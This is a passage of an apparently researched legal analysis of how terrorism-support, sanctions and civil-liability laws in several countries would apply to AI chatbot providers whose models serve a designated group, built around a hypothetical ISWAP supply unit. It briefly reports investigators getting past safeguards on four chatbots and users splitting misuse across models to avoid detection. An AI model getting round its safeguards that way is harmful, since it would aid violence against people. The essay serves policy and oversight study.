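German courts normally hold a search engine only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists, and it becomes liable once someone notifies it of a clear violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible because the AI overview combined its sources into new statements, including some found in none of the sources. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the judges also worried that people harmed by such falsehoods would otherwise have no legal remedy.

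Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to DW, the judges replied that the overview was "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content". They also reasoned that search engines get lenient treatment because the internet would be unusable without them, but people can manage without an AI summary.

Much of this applies to a chatbot, which also composes its answers and often cites no sources. But the ruling is limited evidence of how a court would decide a terrorism case. It was an interim decision about false statements, and Google plans to appeal, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. The publishers wanted the claims stopped, so the court did not have to decide whether anyone at Google had a guilty mind.

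The court also said little about the exemption itself. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the court noted that Article 6(4) allows courts to order even a protected host to end a violation. The publishers could therefore have won an order without showing that Google had lost its protection.

Vetrugno notes that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have taken a similar approach under other German laws, and that the Hamburg case concerned a claim that a chatbot made up. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose view will carry much more weight.

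Losing the exemption would matter less in a terrorism prosecution than in a libel case. The directive's offences require knowledge, and a host that knows about illegal content and does nothing loses its protection anyway. A provider that did not know Hamas was using its model would have a good defence with or without Article 6.

### Canada: facilitation without a particular attack

Section 83.19 of Canada's Criminal Code makes it an offence to knowingly facilitate a terrorist activity, with a maximum of 14 years in prison. The prosecutor does not have to show that the defendant knew which activity he was helping, that anyone had planned or foreseen a particular attack at the time, or that an attack took place.

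This would make it much easier to prosecute a provider that knew Hamas was using its model to improve rockets. The company could not defend itself by saying that it did not know where or when Hamas would fire them. But "knowingly" still applies to the facilitation, so a general awareness that some users are probably terrorists should not be enough. Bookkeeping also does not obviously facilitate a terrorist activity, although a prosecutor might argue that it does if the accounts include payments to rocket crews.

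Section 83.18 covers participating in or contributing to a group's activities for the purpose of making the group better able to carry out or facilitate terrorism. This expressly includes offering "a skill or an expertise" for the group's benefit, which could describe a chatbot's help. In *R v Khawaja* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction of Momin Khawaja, an Ottawa software developer who had built a remote detonator for plotters in Britain. The court stressed that the offence requires a specific intention to make the group better able to carry out or facilitate terrorism, and that cooking a single meal for a known terrorist would not count. A company that served Hamas only for the subscription fee would lack the necessary purpose.

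If a chatbot gave a terrorist group everyday help, prosecutors would probably prefer section 83.03 of Canada's Criminal Code. It bans providing property or "financial or other related services" while knowing that they will benefit a terrorist group. Listed groups automatically count as terrorist groups. Bookkeeping by a chatbot is plausibly a service related to finance, but translation is not, unless a court reads "other related services" very broadly.

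A Canadian company is a party to one of these offences if a senior officer commits it at least partly for the company's benefit, or has the required mental state and directs other staff to do the prohibited act. It is also liable if a senior officer knows that an employee is committing the offence and fails to take all reasonable steps to stop it. Canada has no general exemption that would protect online intermediaries from such a prosecution.

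The Justice for Victims of Terrorism Act also lets victims sue for losses caused by conduct that violates the Criminal Code's terrorism provisions. They must have a connection to Canada, such as citizenship. Unlike American plaintiffs, they do not receive triple damages, but they could base a claim on facilitation without proving that the company knew about the attack that injured them.

### Australia: recklessness and company culture

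Section 102.7 of Australia's Criminal Code bans intentionally giving a terrorist organisation support or resources that would help it prepare, carry out, assist or foster a terrorist act. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the defendant knew that it was a terrorist organisation, and 15 years if the defendant was only reckless about this.

Recklessness means being aware of a substantial risk and taking it without justification. Suppose an analyst tells a manager that an account has a one-in-three chance of belonging to Hamas, and the manager leaves the account open because the customer pays well. An American prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge, and one in three is hardly the "high probability" needed for wilful blindness. But an Australian prosecutor could reasonably argue that the manager was reckless.

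The support must still help with terrorism in some way. Answering questions about rockets would easily meet this test, but bookkeeping and translation might not. A provider that knows only that a tiny fraction of its users are terrorists has probably not been reckless about any one of them, especially if it investigates warnings.

A separate offence, section 102.5, covers training a terrorist organisation. If the government has listed the organisation, the prosecutor does not have to prove that the company knew or suspected it was a terrorist organisation unless the company first points to evidence that it was not reckless. The prosecutor would still have to show that the company intentionally provided training to an organisation, which is difficult if the company thought it was selling subscriptions to individuals.

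Australian law is most unusual in how it attributes fault to companies. A prosecutor can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness through its board or a senior manager, or through its "corporate culture", which the Criminal Code defines to include attitudes, policies and practices in the company or in the part where the offence took place. A company can be at fault if its culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the relevant law, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey that law.

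If messages like the Binance employee's remark about closing "2 eyes" were common in an AI company's safety team, an Australian prosecutor could use them against the company without proving that any director had read them. A company would also have trouble defending itself with a written policy that everyone ignored.

However, a company's culture can establish only the mental part of the offence. An employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the prohibited act, and it is unclear who has done so when software opens the account and writes the answers. The prosecutor might point to the staff who kept the account running. Australian prosecutors have seldom used the culture provisions, so courts have given little guidance.

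Australia protects internet hosts that are unaware of what they are storing, but only from state and territory laws and judge-made law. The terrorism offences are in federal law, so this protection would not cover them. The support and training offences also apply to conduct anywhere in the world.

### Israel: providing a service

Israel's Counter-Terrorism Law of 2016 makes it a crime to provide a service or make resources available to a terrorist organisation in a way that can assist or promote its activities. The maximum sentence under section 23 is five years. A chatbot account is a service in the ordinary sense, and bookkeeping and translation help Hamas function. The prosecutor does not have to link that help to an attack.

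The Israeli offence requires awareness of the relevant facts, including the nature of the customer. Israel's general Penal Law treats a person who suspected a fact and chose not to check it as having been aware of it. If a manager at an AI company suspected that an account belonged to Hamas and decided not to look into it, an Israeli court could treat him as having known that it did. The American test for wilful blindness requires much more than suspicion and a decision not to check.

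A company is responsible if the person who committed the offence was senior enough in its management for a court to treat that person's acts and thoughts as the company's own. This rule would protect a provider if only a junior reviewer had been suspicious. Israel has no general statutory exemption for online hosts.

The effect of the service offence also depends on which organisations Israel designates. In October 2021 it designated six Palestinian civil-society organisations, including the human rights group Al-Haq. In 2022 nine European governments said they had received no substantial information that would justify changing their policy towards the six. A provider that knowingly translated Al-Haq's reports could therefore commit a crime in Israel by serving a customer that much of Europe considered legitimate.

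### Which law requires the least proof

Israel's service offence requires the least proof for most of what Hamas would do with a chatbot. The prosecutor must prove only that the service was useful and that a manager knew, or suspected and did not check. Section 2339B covers about as broad a range of services, but it requires more than suspicion.

Britain's funding offences have an even lower mental requirement, because the defendant need not have suspected anything. They would be the easiest offences to prove if a court decided that a chatbot account was property. When users ask about weapons, the section 54 offence is arguably already the easiest to prove, although the defence of a non-terrorist purpose should protect most providers. The EU directive has the highest mental requirement, since the prosecutor must show that the company knew it was contributing to crime.

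Israel's law may still worry providers less than Britain's or Australia's. A company with no staff or assets in Israel faces little risk from a court there, and countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is also a crime under their own law. All five systems give some protection to a provider that did not know or suspect whom it was serving, but in Britain that provider may soon have to show Ofcom that it tried to find out what its model was being used for.

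| Jurisdiction | Prohibited conduct | Mental state | When the company is responsible | Protection for intermediaries | Hamas's hosted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Inviting support; funding; weapons training; training for terrorism | Funding: reasonable cause to suspect. Weapons training: no proof about the recipient, but a defence of non-terrorist purpose. Other training: knowledge | A senior manager commits the offence within his authority | Hosts of users' information; probably not model answers | Low risk for bookkeeping; high risk for rocket advice once a senior manager knows |
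| European Union | Contributing to a terrorist group; training; aiding and abetting | Knowledge of the contribution to crime or the intended terrorist use | A leading person commits the offence, or supervises a subordinate badly | Digital Services Act, Article 6; probably not model answers | Rocket advice is the main risk; bookkeeping is harder to prosecute |
| Canada | Facilitating terrorism; contributing to a group; providing property or financial and related services | Facilitation: knowledge, but not of a particular attack. Contributing: a purpose of helping terrorism. Services: knowledge that they benefit the group | A senior officer commits or directs the offence, or knowingly fails to stop it | No general exemption | Facilitation fits rocket advice; bookkeeping may be a related service |
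| Australia | Support that would help with terrorism; training | Recklessness about the organisation's status is enough | A board, senior manager or corporate culture supplies the fault | Hosting protection does not cover federal crimes | High risk for rocket advice if managers ignore a substantial risk; bookkeeping is uncertain |
| Israel | Providing a service or resources that can assist the organisation | Awareness, including a suspicion left unchecked | A sufficiently senior person commits the offence | No general exemption | Even bookkeeping and translation are covered |

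## Applying the law to a designated group with a paid chatbot account

Suppose a supply unit of Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), one of the two Boko Haram factions, pays $20 a month for a chatbot that an American provider hosts. The account is in the name of a fictitious haulage firm, and a contact abroad lends his card. For three months the model translates the unit's letters and diagnoses faults in its pickup trucks. Then the unit asks it how to attack an army outpost in Nigeria. The attack goes ahead and injures an American engineer working there.

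The unit is imaginary, but its requests resemble those that Antonia Juelich's interviewees described. The results below are inferences from cases about lessons, scripts, banks and social media.

### The elements of § 2339B

Provision is easy to prove, because the provider runs the model, keeps the account open and returns the answers. The support is the service that ISWAP receives, not the $20 it pays the provider. But if the provider discovered who the customer was and refunded the unused part of the subscription, it would be sending money to ISWAP. Sanctions law generally requires a company to freeze such a balance and report it to the Treasury within ten business days.

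The kind of support is also easy to classify. Translation is a service, a repair plan is expert advice, and an attack plan is at least expert advice and arguably training. A prosecutor could charge the translation alone but would surely emphasise the attack plan to a jury. Repairs can also contribute more directly to violence than the word suggests. Ingram's *The handler was the app* retells a story from Juelich's study in which a chatbot explained how to get motorcycles over a trench. Mechanics tuned the bikes, the riders practised, and then they captured a base.

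The recipient must be ISWAP itself. The unit writes letters and repairs trucks for the organisation, so this is a much clearer case than a fighter asking about his own toothache. The false name does not change who receives the service, but it makes the recipient harder to identify.

Lawyers would argue more about coordination, because nobody at the provider knows that the instructions come from ISWAP. In practice, this argument adds little to the dispute about knowledge. If the provider knows who is asking and keeps answering, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* probably covers its conduct. If it does not know, its lack of knowledge is a simpler defence than a lack of coordination.

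The main dispute is therefore over what the provider knew. The table shows the likely result when one fact changes at a time. Unless otherwise stated, nobody at the provider knows who the customer is.

| Changed fact | § 2339B | § 2339A | Civil aiding and abetting | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one suspects | No offence | No offence | Fails, because the provider is not culpable | Civil penalty possible but probably small |
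| A classifier flags the account and no one reads the flag | Probably no offence, unless managers deliberately avoided reading it | Probably no offence | Probably fails | Civil penalty possible; the flag may make it larger |
| An analyst identifies ISWAP and the account stays open | Strong case from that point on | Only if staff also know of the planned attack | Plausible if staff knew of the attack; weak if they knew only of letters and trucks | Large civil penalty possible; a wilful violation is a crime |
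| A government agency gives notice and the provider delays | Depends on how convincing the notice was and how long the service continued | Only if staff learned of the planned attack | Plausible if staff learned of the attack in time to stop helping | Civil penalty, larger if managers ignored the notice |
| The provider customises the service, knowing it is for ISWAP | Strongest case | Strong if staff know the changes will help an attack | Strongest case, if the service helped the attack | Large civil penalty and possible prosecution |
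| An agent buys parts or sends messages | Provision is easier to prove, but no offence without knowledge | No offence without knowledge or intent | Section 230 helps less, but the provider is still not culpable | More transactions, so more possible violations |
| ISWAP downloads an open-weight model | Probably no offence | Probably no offence | Very weak | Publication is probably exempt, though this is unsettled |

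### What providers look for

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all prohibit terrorist use of their models (Heath, *Closing the Gap*, 2026). In *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, Blazakis (2026) compared their terms and found Google's the most specific, citing particular US sanctions and money-laundering laws. Anthropic reserved the right to report users who try to get around its controls. Blazakis also asked each company's chatbot for material to help Hamas raise money, and all three refused. But he expects real terrorists to pose as charities or cultural projects. Similarly, the haulage firm would have no reason to mention ISWAP.

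A written ban still has some legal value. At the *Taamneh* argument, Twitter's lawyer said Congress had not imposed triple damages on companies whose services terrorists exploited "in contravention of the company's enforced antiterrorism policies", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Enforcement matters because a policy that staff routinely ignored would help the victims' case more than the company's.

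OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company enforces its rules. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known files search for possible violations. Because software can miss a user's intent, trained staff then read the flagged activity in context and assess whether the user has broken the rules or may carry out violence. OpenAI bans offenders, looks for their other accounts and notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

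OpenAI handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account in roughly this way. Software detected the account, and about a dozen employees then reviewed it, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). The Logic reported that OpenAI has since changed its criteria and said it would now refer the same account to the police.

OpenAI's description does not mention checking whether a user belongs to a designated group, though that fact matters most under § 2339B. A reviewer looking for violence might mark the haulage firm's letters about fuel deliveries as low risk.

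Providers can sometimes identify users who hide their identities. Anthropic connected one hacking operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with Russian espionage, and found an operator's online nickname. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts in Russia that promoted a supposedly Israeli institute. But these were major investigations, and a few questions about fuel pumps would be unlikely to prompt one. Malicious users also sometimes divide their work between models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). ISWAP could translate its letters with one company's model and plan attacks with another's, and neither company would see both uses.

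Anthropic's September report covers seven areas of misuse, including conventional weapons but not terrorism. Technology companies share a database for recognising terrorist images and videos, but it would not catch a request for a repair plan because, as Heath notes, it focuses on content and not on the misuse of models.

The questions about the outpost are much more likely to attract attention. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators triggered safeguards on all four chatbots but got around them every time. Anthropic has also added a classifier to its safeguards, according to its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026).

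The most likely outcome is therefore that software flags the attack questions, a reviewer bans the haulage firm's account for violent content, and nobody learns that the customer was ISWAP. The unit then opens another account. The provider has helped ISWAP for three months without committing an offence under § 2339B.

### Is an unread flag knowledge?

Suppose the software flags the account in the first month and nobody opens the flag. If the flag is just a high score for "violent content", it does not identify the customer, so even an employee who read it would not know that the provider was serving ISWAP. The difficult case is a flag containing a reasoning model's note that the haulage firm is probably an ISWAP supply unit, with quotations from the letters as evidence.

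A prosecutor would repeat the argument about software that does an employee's job, and add that the provider built this software to find such customers and could have retrieved the note in seconds.

The usual rules do not support this argument. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents whose knowledge passes to the company. Those rules are older than software that can write an intelligence report, but a court would probably start with them, especially in a criminal case.

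Courts have disagreed about a related question, which is whether police need a warrant to open files that software has flagged as child abuse images but no one at the provider has viewed. In two cases, Google's software matched users' files to images that its staff had previously identified as illegal, and Google reported the users without anyone opening the new files. The Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Miller* (2020) that police did not need a warrant, because a match made it virtually certain what the files contained. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) that they did, partly because no one at Google had looked at the files.

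Those cases concern police searches, and neither court had to decide whether Google had a guilty mind. Matching a known image is also far more reliable than guessing a stranger's employer. But the reasoning in *Miller* suggests that a prosecutor would do better to stress the software's accuracy than to claim that it "knew" something.

Wilful blindness requires someone to believe that a fact is highly probable, so the accuracy of a provider's classifier is central to whether ignoring its flags qualifies. Suppose 1,000 of the provider's 100 million users work for designated groups. The classifier catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. Each flagged user then has only about an 8% chance of working for a designated group. Managers who leave these flags unread may be careless, but they have no reason to think that any one account probably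 belongs to ISWAP.

Then suppose a reasoning model rereads the flagged conversations and discards most of those flagged by mistake, leaving a list of 200 accounts. Managers have seen tests in which nine out of ten such results were correct, so they now have good reason to believe that each account on the list very probably belongs to a designated group. If they tell staff not to open the list, they appear to meet both parts of the *Global-Tech* test.

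The provider could object that its managers had never heard of the haulage firm and so believed nothing about it. That objection seems weak, because a person who believes something about every name on a list still believes it about the names they refuse to read. It would be stronger if the managers knew only that such a list might exist.

*BMG v. Cox* (2018), an earlier copyright suit against the internet provider Cox, supports this distinction. Cox had set its system to delete one company's infringement notices unread. The Fourth Circuit held that negligence was not enough to make Cox liable, but that wilful blindness to specific infringements could be. The Supreme Court has since narrowed copyright liability in its own *Cox* decision, but that decision did not change what wilful blindness means in criminal law.

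An unread flag probably does not give the provider knowledge, and it usually does not amount to wilful blindness either. It can become evidence of wilful blindness if a responsible manager believes that flags of that kind are normally right and arranges for nobody to read them. A backlog caused by a shortage of reviewers would not meet that test, but an email refusing to hire reviewers because of what they might find would be much more damaging to the provider.

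A provider could avoid most of this risk by automatically suspending accounts on the most reliable list. About one in ten suspended customers would be innocent, so the provider would need a quick appeals process. Automatically lowering those accounts' message limits instead of suspending them would be far riskier, because the managers who chose that setting would have decided to keep serving people they thought were probably terrorists.

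### Does the law reward looking less?

A provider will seldom know that one of its customers is ISWAP unless it investigates them, but hiring investigators creates records that could later help to convict the provider. A cautious lawyer might therefore suggest storing fewer conversations, writing vaguer flags and keeping terrorism specialists away from ordinary accounts.

Treating every unread flag as knowledge would make this problem worse, because a company could reduce its liability by switching off the classifier. But if unread flags never counted as knowledge, a company might be tempted to run the classifier for publicity and employ hardly anyone to read the results. The doctrine of wilful blindness covers only the more deliberate cases of this.

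Providers have an incentive to investigate less, but it is probably modest for ordinary accounts. A provider that identifies ISWAP can generally avoid further liability under § 2339B by closing the account, which costs it $20 a month. The incentive is stronger when ISWAP uses the app of a business customer that pays the provider millions. Cutting off the app would be expensive, so the provider might prefer not to learn who uses it.

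Other laws give providers a reason to review flagged activity. The Treasury's sanctions guidelines consider whether a company had "reason to know" and whether it had a good compliance programme, so an unread flag could count against the provider there even if it proved nothing under § 2339B. Plaintiffs in negligence suits, such as the one over the Florida State shooting, also fault companies for failing to notice danger.

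Federal law on child abuse images shows that a rule that depends on what a company knows need not stop it from searching. An online provider must report such images once it actually knows of them, but it has no duty to look. Many large companies search anyway, and together they send millions of reports a year. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because identifying an ISWAP supply unit, unlike matching a known image, is expensive and error-prone.

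AI providers have also expanded some checks in 2026, as OpenAI's new referral criteria and Anthropic's new classifier show. But companies are more likely to announce the checks they add than the ones they drop, and the announced changes concern violence and weapons more than membership of designated groups.

Congress could improve the incentives by shielding providers from liability if they screen their accounts, review the most reliable flags within a fixed time and act on what they find. It had a similar aim when it passed Section 230. Making providers liable for everything they should have found would be simpler, but they might respond by closing the accounts of Nigerian mechanics and hauliers who have nothing to do with ISWAP.

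### Once someone at the company knows

The provider's legal position changes once an analyst reads the letters and concludes that the haulage firm belongs to ISWAP. A court would probably treat the analyst's knowledge as the company's, because finding such users is the analyst's job. Each later translation would then look like knowing support.

The analyst does have to believe the conclusion. A report that gives it a 40% chance of being true would not prove knowledge, although a sensible company would investigate further. The company could also close the account without resolving the doubt. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether some scientists' research was legitimate and banned their accounts anyway.

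A government notice might say that a named account belongs to ISWAP, or it might contain only a telephone number and a request for help. The provider can reasonably take time to confirm it has the right customer. But § 2339B has no grace period, so a provider that already believes the notice takes a risk by waiting even a few days. Suspending the account during the check would remove most of that risk. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company aims to review outside notices "as quickly as possible".

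Such notices may be rare or vague for now. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the structures for sharing government intelligence with AI developers still have to be built. An agency might also prefer the account to stay open so that it can watch ISWAP. The provider would want that request in writing, which is what the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau advises banks to get in similar situations. A written request would make prosecution very unlikely, but it might not stop victims from suing, and the provider might still need a sanctions licence.

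Customising the service matters most when the provider knows who the customer is. An engineer who adapts the model to truck manuals for what she believes is a haulage firm has not knowingly helped ISWAP. If she knows the customer is ISWAP, the provider can no longer rely on its main civil defence, which is that it gave ISWAP the same service as everyone else. Victims would still have to connect her work to the attack.

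An agent that orders brake parts and messages drivers makes the provider's help more concrete, but does not in itself give the provider knowledge. Its dealings with outsiders may, however, lead to knowledge. If a parts dealer complains to the provider that its software has been buying for ISWAP, an employee has a specific warning to investigate.

### If ISWAP downloads the model

Publishing an open-weight model is probably not an offence under § 2339B if ISWAP is just one of many that download it. This would not change if the provider discovered the download a year later, because by then it would not be providing anything.

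The case would be harder if ISWAP publicly announced that it was waiting for the next release. Managers who read the announcement and published the model anyway would know that ISWAP was likely to get it. They could argue that publishing something for everyone is not providing it *to* ISWAP, just as a broadcaster does not serve ISWAP by airing a weather forecast that its fighters watch. *Holder*'s protection for independent speech supports that argument by analogy. The opposite rule would also let a designated group obstruct any publication by saying it wanted a copy. No court is known to have decided the question.

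Some developers make people apply before downloading a model. Knowingly approving an application from ISWAP would be much closer to an ordinary sale, because the developer would have chosen that recipient. A company that rents out access to somebody else's open-weight model is in the same position as any other host. It has accounts and perhaps logs, and it can stop the service.

The law therefore reaches open-weight developers least, even though users can remove their models' safeguards most easily. Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, name open-source models as one of two issues that counterterrorism agencies should not overlook. Material-support prosecutions are unlikely to solve the open-source issue, and a company that cared only about § 2339B might prefer publishing a model to hosting it.

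### Who would bring a case

Even a strong case under § 2339B might never reach court. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the haulage firm belonged to ISWAP, and their best evidence might be an intercepted call that an intelligence agency wanted to keep secret. They would also ordinarily need approval from the Justice Department's National Security Division to bring terrorism charges.

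The government also has reasons to hesitate before prosecuting. It benefits when providers share what they find, and charging a company based on its own analyst's report would discourage others from writing such reports. The department's policies also favour companies that disclose violations, cooperate and fix the problem. A prosecution therefore seems likely only if managers knew about ISWAP and kept the customer anyway, as Lafarge's did.

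Section 2339A might not have applied if the attack had hurt only Nigerian soldiers, depending on its method and its links to the United States.

The engineer can sue under § 2333 as an American, but most of ISWAP's victims are Nigerians and cannot. If the provider had knowingly translated letters for years and no American was hurt, it could have committed a serious crime without facing a claim under that section.

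Members of the US military could also be plaintiffs. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces. If a similar operation led to an attack, injured sailors would meet the nationality requirement. An aiding-and-abetting claim would also depend on which Iranian force was behind the attack, because the Revolutionary Guard is on the US list but the regular navy is not. The statute also bars claims over acts of war, although a 2018 amendment excludes designated groups from the definition of "military force" for that purpose.

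Victims must also discover that the attackers used a chatbot. The provider controls the logs and may have deleted them, and a court will seldom order it to produce documents before the victims have made a plausible claim. The engineer's lawyers might learn about the haulage firm only from a captured laptop or a defector, or from following up a clue in a provider's threat report. Anthropic did not name the users in its Yemen case, but Volz thinks the context makes clear that they were Houthis. Some companies may publish less to avoid giving victims' lawyers such clues.

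The Treasury does not have to prove that an American was injured or that the provider acted knowingly, so it could act in most of the cases in the table. If nobody suspected the haulage firm and the provider reported the mistake itself, the starting point for the penalty on three $20 payments would be $30.
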